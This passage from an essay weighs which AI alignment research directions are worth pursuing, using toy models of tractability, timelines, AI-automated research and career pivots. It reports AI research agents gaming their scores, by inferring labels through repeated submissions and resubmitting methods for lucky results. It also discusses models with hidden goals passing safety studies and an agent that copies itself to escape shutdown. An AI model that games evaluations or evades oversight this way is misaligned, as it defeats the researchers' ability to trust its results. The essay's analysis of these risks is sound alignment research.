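| Ease and importance unrelated | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Most bottlenecks are hard | 1 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 9.2% |

Researchers do as well as if they had chosen at random in the first case, and less than half as well in the second. In both cases Alice leaves and Bob stays, so we can't tell which case we are in from the make-up of the field.

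In an old field, the easy problems that remain are probably mostly unimportant, because people have already solved the ones that were both easy and important. This reasoning is weaker for alignment, where new AI systems keep creating problems that nobody could have worked on before. For example, researchers could barely study debate between language models in 2018.

Favouring feasible problems can mislead theorists too. Someone who can prove theorems about idealised agents gets tangible results, and may continue for years without learning whether the theorems apply to any real system. One critic of agent foundations thinks newcomers are drawn to it because speculating about agents is more fun than running experiments. If so, researchers may choose agent foundations for its appeal even when other problems matter more.

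### Is it just good prioritisation?

One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* answered that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. If the hard problem is five times as important but a researcher-year is 20 times less likely to solve it, a year spent on the easy problem is worth four times as much. On this view, Alice was right to leave, and the field is better off because she found out within months. The reviewer also agreed with another commenter that most work in many fields is poor while a few people do good work anyway, so a field can make progress even if most of its members are streetlighting.

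This is the right way to compare two problems, but it needs the right measure of progress. If Bob's experiments don't bear on anything that has to be solved, he has solved 0% of what matters, however many papers he publishes. The reply works only if results are a reasonable guide to progress on something important, which Wentworth disputes.

Many researchers tell Wentworth that their work is a useful part of some larger solution. He answers that this is a demanding claim, because it is hard to design a part without knowing what the other parts will require of it. Debate answers this objection better than most work does, because Buhl and colleagues listed what else must be true for debate to make an AI research agent safe, so people can at least argue about whether the list is complete. But their argument covers only low-stakes settings, and Soares worries about a system that doesn't stay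 in one.

Tractability may also depend on who is attempting the problem. Wentworth thinks that people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc often see where to start on the hard problems, because they can borrow tools from other subjects. He blames the field's recruitment, which has relied heavily on university effective altruism clubs, and wants to bring in people with that technical knowledge and let them form a mostly separate community. The reviewer called these proposals misguided and said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of some of the field's newcomers. But if he is even partly right about who can make progress, Alice's failure is evidence about people like her, and a field that estimates feasibility from her experience will underestimate it.

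Even someone who fully accepts the tractability reply may have reason to work on theory. Another commenter agreed that mainstream safety research was valuable but pointed out that it was far less neglected, so an extra researcher would add less there.

### Did AI itself change?

Other critics think researchers moved to experiments because AI had changed. One of them called agent foundations a "castle in the clouds". Early arguments about AI risk relied on analogies with evolution and on simplifying assumptions, such as an agent with unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Then researchers began to succeed with neural networks, which run on limited computing power and whose inner workings people can inspect and alter. This critic thinks the field's biggest mistake was taking so long to start experimenting.

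*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar argument from the history of deep learning. Nearly all of the field's progress came from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, so progress on aligning deep learning systems will probably come the same way.

Part of the first criticism is mistaken, because work on embedded agency tries to do without that boundary. The historical argument is harder to answer. Before large language models, many specialists in language said that neural networks only matched surface patterns and had made no progress on meaning. Someone in 2019 could likewise have dismissed GPT-2 as streetlighting. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that the specialists' position became much harder to hold as the networks grew.

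Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor and that progress on a hard problem doesn't have to look like a direct attack on it. He complained that in alignment the poor work attracts the most attention and followers. The commenter replied that this had also been true of AI capabilities, where the early papers on GPT-2 and on scaling were unpopular or went almost unnoticed. Wentworth proposed judging work by whether it will still be useful once other people have solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed in ways nobody can predict. He wasn't against experiments as such, since he thought that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, might well lead to solutions of the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

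The history of deep learning is also a limited guide. Crude tricks worked because researchers could see when a network was wrong and try something else. In Carol's case, the sensors may show nothing wrong. We can expect experiments to fix the failures that people can detect, but we can learn little from deep learning's history about failures that go undetected.

### Reasoning from an all-powerful system

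Hendrycks and Woodside object to what they call asymptotic reasoning, a habit behind much theoretical work. A researcher imagines a system of unlimited intelligence, observes that it could defeat some safety measure, and concludes that the measure is worthless. They think this habit makes research much less tractable, because nobody knows what kind of system will first become superintelligent. Researchers therefore have nothing concrete to study and rarely find out whether they are making progress.

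Hendrycks and Woodside also think the reasoning is one-sided, because it assumes that the attacker's abilities increase to the limit while the defender's stay the same. If both improve, the difference between them is what matters. Large companies pursue profit and sometimes behave badly, but in many countries they don't have their rivals' leaders murdered, because a government is watching them. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that AI systems could restrain each other in a similar way.

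They answer the worry about loopholes with a comparison from law. Companies avoid tax by exploiting gaps in precisely worded rules, but defendants rarely escape a murder conviction through a gap in the definition of murder, because a judge or jury can apply standards such as "reasonable" and "intent". An AI judge could do the same, as long as the system it judges is not too much more intelligent than it is.

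Finally, they think the risk of extinction can be reduced by degrees, even though extinction itself either happens or doesn't. Nobody has proved that RSA encryption is unbreakable, but internet security has long relied on it. Security engineers try to make each attack harder, and going from 99.9% safe to 99.99% safe is a large gain. If those are yearly probabilities, the expected time before a catastrophe rises from 1,000 years to 10,000.

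This is a strong case against demanding a guarantee before doing anything. It is weaker against Soares, whose argument depends only on a system outgrowing the methods its developers used to control it, not on the system being all-powerful. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that a system far more intelligent than all the others would be very hard to restrain, and that AI systems might collude. They conclude that the world should never let such a large gap in intelligence develop. Soares would say that this assumes the difficult part has already gone well.

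A comment on Soares's post offered a more modest defence of indirect work. It was apparently from Cotton-Barratt, whose proposal for truthful AI Soares had criticised. Cotton-Barratt wrote that he couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and that if he worked on it too early he would probably produce work he later judged to have missed the point. He preferred to work on several related things and check from time to time whether the central problem had become clearer. He still wanted more people to work on it directly, and many people to spend at least a little time trying to understand it. This answers the charge of flinching, because he looked at the problem and explained what would change his mind. However, this approach is slow. Another commenter expected the field to solve the real problems eventually by working on one tractable problem after another, but thought that would take far too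 long.

### Do partial solutions add up?

Steinhardt's advice to start with whatever could reveal failure fastest supports Wentworth if alignment is a single project whose parts must all succeed, because success on the easy parts is worth nothing if the hard part fails. If alignment is more like a series of barriers that each stop some dangers, every barrier helps and it makes sense to build the easy ones first.

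A small model can represent both views. Suppose each safety measure misses a tenth of dangerous actions, independently of the others. Suppose also that there is a probability q that something defeats every measure at once, as a sharp left turn might. With n measures, the chance that a dangerous action succeeds is

q + (1 − q) × 0.1ⁿ

| Measures | q = 0.1% | q = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
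| 1 | 10.1% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 20.08% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 20.01% |

The first measure is valuable on either assumption, but the value of the fourth depends on q. If q is 0.1%, the fourth measure removes nearly half of the remaining risk, almost as much as eliminating q would. If q is 20%, it removes 0.07 percentage points, while research that lowers q from 20% to 19% removes a full point. Someone who believes the second column should want people working on q even if progress there is more than ten times harder.

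People who expect a low q usually expect AI to develop gradually. According to *Why I expect successful narrow alignment*, if AI emerges gradually or in many places at once, people can plausibly use testing and ordinary engineering to deal with safety problems as they arise. Soares expects AI's abilities to quickly outpace alignment, which would make q high.

Researchers can partly test whether partial solutions add up by planting faults in an AI system's work, running two safety measures on it and counting the faults that both miss. If each measure misses 10% and they fail independently, about 1% of the faults will get past both. If 8% get past both, the measures share a weakness and the second adds little. The view that partial solutions add up would also gain support if methods designed for one generation of models kept working on the next.

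The clearest evidence for Soares's view would be a joint failure, in which several methods that had worked well all fail when a model becomes more capable, especially if the model gained its new abilities outside training. But he denies that his view predicts much more advance warning than people already had in 2022, so each new generation of models on which the methods succeed counts against it only slightly. Suppose the chance that a generation avoids a joint failure is 95% if partial solutions add up and 80% if Soares is right. Starting from even odds, five generations without a joint failure would raise the probability that partial solutions add up to 70%. One joint failure after that would lower it to 37%.

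## How do timelines and AI systems that do research change feasibility?

A research direction that takes fifteen years has little direct value if the AI systems it is meant for arrive in five. Forecasts of when they will arrive differ by decades, so someone comparing directions has to average each direction's value over a range of possible dates.

### The chance of finishing in time

For each possible date, multiply its probability by the chance that the work is complete by then, and add up the results:

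chance of finishing in time = Σ P(arrival at t) × P(work complete by t)

Here are two invented forecasts and two invented projects. The last two columns assume that each project would succeed given unlimited time.

| Critical systems arrive in | Early forecast | Late forecast | Oversight method complete | Theory of agents complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 40% | 5% | 50% | 2% |
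| 6 years | 30% | 10% | 75% | 8% |
| 12 years | 20% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 25 years | 10% | 60% | 95% | 70% |

On the early forecast, the theory's chance is 0.4 × 2% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 16%, and the oversight method's chance is 70%. On the late forecast, the chances are about 50% and 90%. In the earlier two-world example, scalable oversight was worth six times as much as agent foundations. If that example didn't account for the deadline, multiplying by these chances makes scalable oversight worth about 26 times as much on the early forecast and 11 times as much on the late one.

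The median date in the early forecast is six years away. Someone who planned for that date alone would give the theory an 8% chance, half the correct figure. Four-fifths of the theory's chance comes from the two later dates, which have a combined probability of only 30%. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* thinks people often make this mistake of treating the most likely date as certain, and so undervalue research that would be useful if they were wrong.

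Work may also do more good under some timelines than others. The research organisation Forethought estimates in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI systems fully automate AI research in two to ten years. Within that range, it estimates that direct work has the most leverage on shorter timelines and funding on longer ones. This counts against slow theoretical research, which is least likely to be ready on the shorter timelines, where direct work matters most.

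The two forecasts have medians of 6 and 25 years, but switching between them changes the relative value of the two projects by a factor of only 2.4. The earlier guess about the chance that a year of agent foundations work succeeds could easily be wrong by more than that. Two people who disagree about which direction to choose may therefore learn more by discussing how likely agent foundations is to work than by discussing timelines.

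### Wentworth's case that timelines hardly matter

Wentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, estimates that a team would need about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best existing alignment idea. He argues that if AGI is closer than that, people should implement that idea. If it is further away, they should look for better ideas and a better basic understanding, and it makes little difference whether they have 10 years or 100. For decisions about training new researchers, he puts the cut-off at about five years.

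One commenter objected that some work, such as defining agency, is unlikely to produce useful results without a lot of time. Wentworth replied that this was the crux of their disagreement. He expects most of the basic progress that matters to come from "convergent subproblems", which block progress on many different approaches. Solving one of these also helps people working on quicker projects.

Suppose a fifteen-year programme consists of five such subproblems, each taking three years. If critical systems arrive after five years, researchers will have solved one subproblem, and other people can use the solution. If the programme is useful only when all five parts are complete, the work finished by then is of no use. The table above is based on this second assumption.

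Wentworth's example is his own work on abstraction, which began with questions in agent foundations but could help people build tools for looking inside trained networks. Löbian cooperation has no comparable use so far. His argument therefore supports only part of agent foundations, and he is sceptical of any work on agency that doesn't address a shared bottleneck. Scalable oversight has shared bottlenecks too, such as obfuscated arguments, which are a problem for anyone who wants to check a long argument by breaking it into parts.

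Other commenters thought that timelines matter because they are evidence about what the first dangerous systems will look like. If those systems arrive within ten years, they will probably resemble current models. If they take thirty years, methods for interpreting today's networks might fail completely on the systems that replace them. Wentworth agreed that the type of system matters a great deal but thought people should directly study which type to expect. The type of system probably matters less for debate and agent foundations than for interpretability, because a debate judge doesn't need to know how the debaters work inside, and theorems about agents usually aren't about neural networks.

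Another commenter compared AI to aviation. Scientists had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were testing aircraft. The commenter argued that if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the important theory behind it must already exist, so it's probably too late to begin a research career that will produce nothing for five years. This is a good argument about the theory needed to build AGI, but it's weaker for the theory needed to make AGI safe, since developers could build AGI without that theory.

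Wentworth's argument also depends on when people read it. In 2022, he could say that most forecasters were very confident AI would not take off within 18 months. Someone who now sees a substantial chance of takeoff in the next 18 months should care about timelines even by Wentworth's reasoning. That person would need an idea that is ready to implement, and scalable oversight has more of these than agent foundations.

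### Which research can people check?

The calculation so far is based on people doing the research at roughly their present speed. Under many alignment plans, AI systems would do much of it instead.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes aiming first for AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He argues that building these systems is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that they could then help with the remaining work on aligning one. Developers may fail to build such systems even if their models are capable enough, because they need to tell good research from bad to train the models and trust their results.

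Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people check them. Work that tries to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users, is the easiest to check. In empirical research, people also have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations by making further predictions. Mathematicians can check proofs. In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. His examples include developing a theory of agency, working out how AI might become dangerous, and deciding whether all the evidence makes a convincing safety case. He thinks people have a fairly good record of judging empirical science but a weak record of judging philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where disagreements persist.

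Scalable oversight and agent foundations both include some work that people can test or prove and some that they can only judge by argument. Carlsmith classifies the original papers on debate and amplification as conceptual, because nobody could usefully test the proposals when they came out. Better models later made debate testable in practice. In agent foundations, people can check a proof, but they have to argue about whether it addresses the right problem.

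### Research with a score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem from scalable oversight: how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

share recovered = (trained model − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Wen and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and closed 0.23 of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model could reach with correct labels. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, closed 0.97 of the gap in five days, for about $18,000. If the weak model got 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80%, those results would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

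The agents' results were weaker outside the original test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another method failed on coding. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on a larger model with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, so they changed one answer at a time and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose.

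Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities. They also hid one safety test for each failure from the agents.

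The agents' leading method beat the untreated model on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents didn't eliminate the failures. In two runs on flattery, they closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is.

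A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these attempts resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance. None produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The two studies had different results on whether agents need people to suggest where to look. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each one started from a different direction, because otherwise they all converged on a few ideas. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting with human ideas, even when they gave each of five agents a different one. It is therefore unclear how much human judgement about promising ideas still adds when agents have a score to guide their search.

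### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without a score. The agents were given the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, so they couldn't find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded Claude's papers as they would for a leading conference.

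The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They had found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests and wrote up negative results. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five.

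Feedback didn't help much. AI reviewers kept telling the agents that their papers weren't good enough and identified many of the flaws that the researchers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers in mind, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes on one of the questions, so the failures weren't limited to one system. But the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research, and the results could go out of date quickly.

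The study also included a survey of twelve collaborators, taken before they saw any results. Nearly all expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but they didn't. People who choose a direction because they think AI can't yet do the practical work in it may be underestimating AI in the same way.

### What happens to scalable oversight?

AI labour should make the measurable part of scalable oversight much more tractable. Agents could try hundreds of debate formats on questions with known answers and keep the formats that help a weak judge most. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers used for training, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers.

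Agents may soon run such experiments for less money, so this doesn't mean another person should spend a year on them. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving to designing tests. Someone who designs a test that is hard to cheat may now contribute more than someone who invents a method to pass it.

Tests are hardest to design for the problems that matter most. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these failures with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, and warn that more serious failures may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time. Each attempt to fix such a failure would take much longer, so safety progress might fall behind capabilities progress.

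Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why AI systems that do research could mislead people without intending to. Developers would train these systems partly on human approval, so their remaining mistakes would tend to be ones that people don't notice. They may also make mistakes unlike those humans make. Before releasing a new system, somebody has to combine all the research into a single judgement about whether that system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

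This last step can go wrong even if every study is correct as far as it goes. Suppose you start with a 50% chance that a new model has hidden goals, and ten studies all find it safe. A safe model would always pass each study, and a model with hidden goals would pass half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance of hidden goals falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But if they all share an assumption about how models work, with a 20% chance that it is false and that any model would therefore pass all ten, the chance of hidden goals is still about 17%, more than 100 times higher.

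Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods don't deal with this. Debate assumes that judgements on the steps of an argument are easy to combine. Here, experts disagree about how to judge some of the steps, and the answers depend on each other in complicated ways.

That makes oversight research both harder and more important. If developers rely on AI systems to do most alignment research, they need a way to check that research, and better oversight would improve every other direction that uses AI labour. Someone entering the field could study how to combine uncertain, related evidence, which has received much less attention than debate between two models about a single answer. Researchers can already study this with sandwiching experiments.

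The AI reviewers' verdicts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are only weak evidence that AI systems can judge research. Both papers under review were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### Cheap proofs and expensive definitions

Agent foundations could also benefit, because much of it is mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a result as an example of a task with a clear standard of success. They note that models have written convincing but false proofs, though formal proof checkers can catch these. The mathematics AI systems produced in 2026 suggests proofs may become easy to produce.

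A proof checker can't check whether the definitions in a theorem capture what people care about. Suppose an AI system proves that every agent of a certain kind "accepts correction", defined as never interfering with its off switch. An agent that had already copied itself to another computer could satisfy this definition, so people who relied on the theorem would be in danger even though it was true.

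How much AI speeds up theoretical research depends on how much of the time goes to proofs and how much to finding the right concepts. Suppose a theory programme would take people fifteen years, split evenly between the two. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the programme takes 7.5 + 0.75 = 8.25 years. Even if the proofs took no time, it would be only nine months shorter. Now suppose an oversight programme would take people four years, with 80% of that spent on experiments. If agents can do the experiments ten times faster, the programme takes 0.8 + 0.32 = 1.12 years. With these guesses, AI labour makes oversight research 3.6 times as fast and theory 1.8 times as fast, so it increases the difference in feasibility.

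Proofs that take little effort to produce might also speed up the search for concepts. A researcher who proposes a definition today may need months to discover that it has absurd consequences. If an AI system could find them in an hour, the researcher could try many more definitions. This would help less if the work is serial in Soares's sense, meaning that people must fully absorb each concept before they can develop the next.

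### Should people leave theory to AI systems?

If AI systems will soon do research far faster than people, theoretical work that people do now saves little time. At 50 times human speed, an AI system would need about five weeks to repeat five years of work. Those years might be better spent making sure developers can trust the system when it arrives.

Carlsmith gives this view some support. He expects that building a superintelligence safely will take conceptual advances that people can't immediately test. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build the first trustworthy AI systems that do research without major advances of this kind, mostly through a lot of empirical work. Those systems could then run experiments to improve the methods people use to check conceptual work.

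The plan would fail if developers need a better theory of agents before they can trust any AI system to do research. As Carlsmith points out, the theory then couldn't come from the systems it is supposed to make trustworthy. People would have to produce it themselves or get it from weaker AI systems. The plan also needs a period when AI systems are capable enough to do the research and developers can still control them. Carlsmith expects such a period, but it could be short.

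*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives another reason to do some theory now. People can use even a very incomplete research agenda to direct future AI systems, whereas people without one must rely more on the systems' own judgement about what matters. A critic replied that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because researchers could have spent the time on existing systems or on policy. The critic added that a mistaken theory might mislead the AI systems, and that theorists have an obvious motive for believing that unfinished theory is useful.

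Even the critic's figure raises the theory's expected value. On the early forecast, the theory had a 16% chance of being ready in time. If it keeps a tenth of its value when it is late, its expected value is about 25% of its full value, compared with 16% if late work were worth nothing. Scalable oversight is still far ahead in the example, but the deadline becomes a weaker reason to avoid theory.

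People may also need to understand a subject before they can judge what AI systems write about it. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones. The human graders had worked on the same questions for months and could tell which flaws were fatal. If judging a theory of agents takes similar experience, the roughly eight people working in agent foundations are very few to judge all the theory that AI systems could produce.

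The strength of this argument depends on how quickly people's judgement worsens as concepts move beyond those they developed themselves. A small group of theorists would be very valuable if understanding today's theory let them follow work several steps ahead of it, but their preparation wouldn't help much if their judgement failed after one step.

AI systems that do research also change which theoretical work is worth doing. Proving another theorem now may only save an AI system an afternoon of work later. A collection of cases that any good definition of an agent must handle, such as an agent that copies itself before anyone can switch it off, would let people reject bad theories even if they couldn't have improved on those theories themselves.

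### If development pauses

Some researchers think agent foundations would be most useful if AI progress stalled, or if governments halted work on superintelligence after developers had built AI systems that could be trusted to do research. In the second case, those systems would have time to develop the theory, and people who already knew the subject could supervise them.

The earlier table shows why a pause helps slow research most in relative terms. Suppose a pause delays critical systems from year three to year twelve. The chance that the oversight method is ready in time rises from 50% to 90%, a little less than double, while the chance for the theory rises from 2% to 30%, fifteen times as high.

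Waiting to begin the theory until a pause looks likely would avoid wasting effort if there is no pause, but a field this small would need years to expand. Wentworth mentions three to five years of technical study before a talented newcomer is likely to make important progress, which could use up half of a nine-year pause. Keeping a small group going would let the field grow sooner.

This is a strong reason to work on theory only for someone who thinks a pause is fairly likely. On the early forecast, a 10% chance of the pause described above raises the theory's overall chance of being ready from 16.2% to 17.3%, and a 50% chance raises it to 21.8%. MIRI left agent foundations to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI research. If the campaign succeeds, agent foundations work will have a much better chance of being finished in time.

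## When should a researcher move from one direction to another?

In the two-world example, a year of scalable oversight was worth 0.082 and a year of agent foundations 0.0136. Those values are for an average researcher who already has the right training. Someone deciding what to do next also has to consider how good they would be at the new work, who would do it otherwise, and how long the move would take.

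### What one person adds

The value of a researcher's work in a direction is the average value of work there multiplied by their personal fit, which is their output relative to the average researcher. The average is six times as high in scalable oversight as in agent foundations, so someone should choose agent foundations only if their fit is more than six times as high there. A difference that large would be surprising between two kinds of programming, but it is less surprising when one direction depends on finding new theorems, which many capable people never do.

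Fit also depends on what other people can do. Suppose an engineer can produce 10 units of oversight research a year or 5 units of theory, while a logician can produce 2 or 4. The engineer is better at both, but if the field needs some of each, the engineer should do the oversight work and the logician the theory. Swapping roles would gain 1 unit of theory but lose 8 of oversight. Economists call this comparative advantage. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair says he thinks one more person would generally do more good by slowing down AI than by working on agent foundations, but he works on agent foundations partly because theory is his comparative advantage.

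The value of taking a job depends on who would get it otherwise. If a team researching AI debate has one job open and the runner-up would do it 90% as well, the person who takes it adds a tenth of a researcher's output, plus whatever the runner-up does instead. Because there are few jobs for theorists, a new theorist is less likely to displace someone from one, but may compete with other theorists for a small pool of grants.

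### The pivot penalty

The best general evidence on the cost of moving comes from outside AI safety. Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature*, studied about 26 million scientific papers and more than a million patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals its author had cited in earlier work. If u and v are lists of how often each journal appears in the two sets of references, the distance moved is

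1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if the two sets have no journals in common. For example, an author who has cited logic and philosophy journals equally, and now cites logic and machine-learning journals equally, has moved a distance of 0.5.

About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. This gap appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

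Some of this could be selection, since people whose work is going badly have more reason to leave it. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that unexpectedly pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a substantial penalty. So the penalty probably comes at least partly from moving itself.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty for changing fields even among applicants to doctoral programmes outside their previous discipline, who have little expertise or reputation to lose. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The study also has suggestive evidence that a letter from a referee who publishes in the new field removes about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. Although this evidence is about how evaluators judge applicants, not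 how well applicants do afterwards, it is a reason to find a collaborator in the new field before applying for jobs or grants there.

These averages don't settle whether a particular researcher should move. Citations measure attention from other researchers, so a paper on a neglected problem can reduce risk and still get few citations, because few people work on the problem. The measure of distance also compares a paper with its author's past work, so someone who stays in a new field gradually stops counting as an outsider. The drop from 7% to 2% therefore applies more to the first papers after a move than to the next twenty years of work.

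The distance between two directions also depends on which problem the researcher takes up in the new one. Training debaters and proving results about Löbian cooperation require very different skills, but there are shorter moves between debate and agent foundations. The theory of debate is mostly complexity theory, and a logician might contribute to the work on prover-estimator debate after a few months of reading. An engineer could test whether trained networks satisfy the assumptions of a theorem about agents without learning to prove one.

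### A break-even rule

Suppose a researcher has H years left in which their work can matter. These might end when critical AI systems arrive, when AI systems take over the research, or when the researcher retires. Moving takes r years of retraining, and afterwards the researcher is m times as productive as before, relative to the average in each direction. Moving pays if

(H − r) × m × new value > H × old value

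where both values are per year of work and already include any harm from side-effects. Rearranging, the new direction must be at least H / ((H − r) × m) times as valuable as the old one. This table shows the required ratio when retraining takes a year.

| Years left (H) | m = 0.5 | m = 0.8 | m = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
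| 10 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.88 |

If retraining takes a year, a researcher with five years left who would be 80% as productive after moving needs a new direction about 1.6 times as valuable as the current one. With two years left, they need one 2.5 times as valuable, because retraining takes up half the time. A researcher who would be more productive after moving can sometimes justify a slightly less valuable direction, if they have enough time to make up for the lost year.

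H affects the required ratio much more when it is short. With m at 0.8, raising H from two years to five lowers the required ratio by more than a third, while raising it from ten to twenty lowers the ratio by about 5%. Someone who is unsure about H can use the average, as long as critical systems won't arrive during the retraining. The early forecast in the section on timelines has a median of 6 years but an average of 7.9, because of the small chance of a late arrival. At m = 0.8, the required ratio is 1.43 with the average and 1.50 with the median.

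Suppose a theorist with five years left accepts that scalable oversight is six times as valuable as their own direction in the two-world example. They should move if they would keep more than about 21% of their productivity. An oversight researcher would have to become 7.5 times as productive to justify moving the other way. If the chance of world A is 34%, the two directions are equally valuable, and neither researcher should move unless they would be at least 25% more productive afterwards.

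Those answers are only as reliable as the value estimates behind them. By 80,000 Hours' standard, which treats a factor of 30 as a close call, almost no comparison between directions is reliable enough to show that a threshold of 1.6 or 2.5 has been met. A small estimated advantage is therefore a poor reason to give up a year. A researcher who tries the work can usually learn more about m than about which direction is more valuable.

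Under the rule, the years someone has already spent in a direction matter only because of the skills they would lose by leaving.

### Trying the work before moving

The break-even rule assumes a move is permanent. If researchers can go back, a direction that isn't good enough to justify a permanent move may still be worth trying.

Suppose a researcher with five years left is considering a direction 1.4 times as valuable as their own. They don't know how productive they would be there, and think m is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.2. The average is 0.8, so committing to the move would be worth

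4 × 0.8 × 1.4 = 4.48

compared with 5 for staying. They should stay if those are the only options.

Suppose they can discover m in the first six months of retraining. If m is 1.2, they finish the year of retraining and work in the new direction for four more, which is worth 4 × 1.2 × 1.4 = 6.72. If m is 0.4, they return to their old work for the remaining 4.5 years, which is worth 4.5. The average is 5.61, so the trial is worthwhile even though half of such trials fail. It remains worthwhile as long as its result is right at least 73% of the time.

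With only two years left, the same trial isn't worthwhile even if its result is always right. A successful move would be worth 1.68 and a retreat 1.5, which average 1.59, while staying is worth 2. Someone with a short H is therefore better off looking for a move that needs less retraining.

How long a trial must last depends on how soon the work gives feedback. Google DeepMind's interpretability team aims to find out within two weeks whether a line of research is working, and if it isn't, they may try another approach to the same problem (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The team accepts that some research, such as developing new kinds of network, needs longer. Two weeks would show very little about someone's fit for agent foundations, where Wentworth expects a talented newcomer to need years of study before making important progress.

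### Leaving agent foundations for experiments

The critic who called agent foundations a "castle in the clouds" once took that approach but gave it up as infeasible, having come to think that nobody could put even correct theoretical results into practice.

The critic stayed longer than they now think they should have because the theory was more fun. They also suspect that some researchers stay to avoid admitting that they wasted years. Enjoyment can make someone more productive, so it belongs in m, but the wish to justify past work doesn't belong in the calculation.

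### Leaving mechanistic interpretability

The other detailed accounts concern mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. It has more people and better experiments than agent foundations, but researchers pursuing its most ambitious version also want a deep understanding that may take a long time to produce anything useful.

Daniel Tan spent six months on mechanistic interpretability and then moved to what he called "prosaic" interpretability, which studies models mainly through experiments on their behaviour and relies less on a theory of their internals. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) writes that he wanted to know what goals and beliefs a model has. He had hoped to find out with sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that break a model's internal activity into pieces people might be able to interpret.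 His attempts to trace how those pieces work together had only modest results, and when he looked for the mechanism that makes a small model refuse requests, he largely found nothing.

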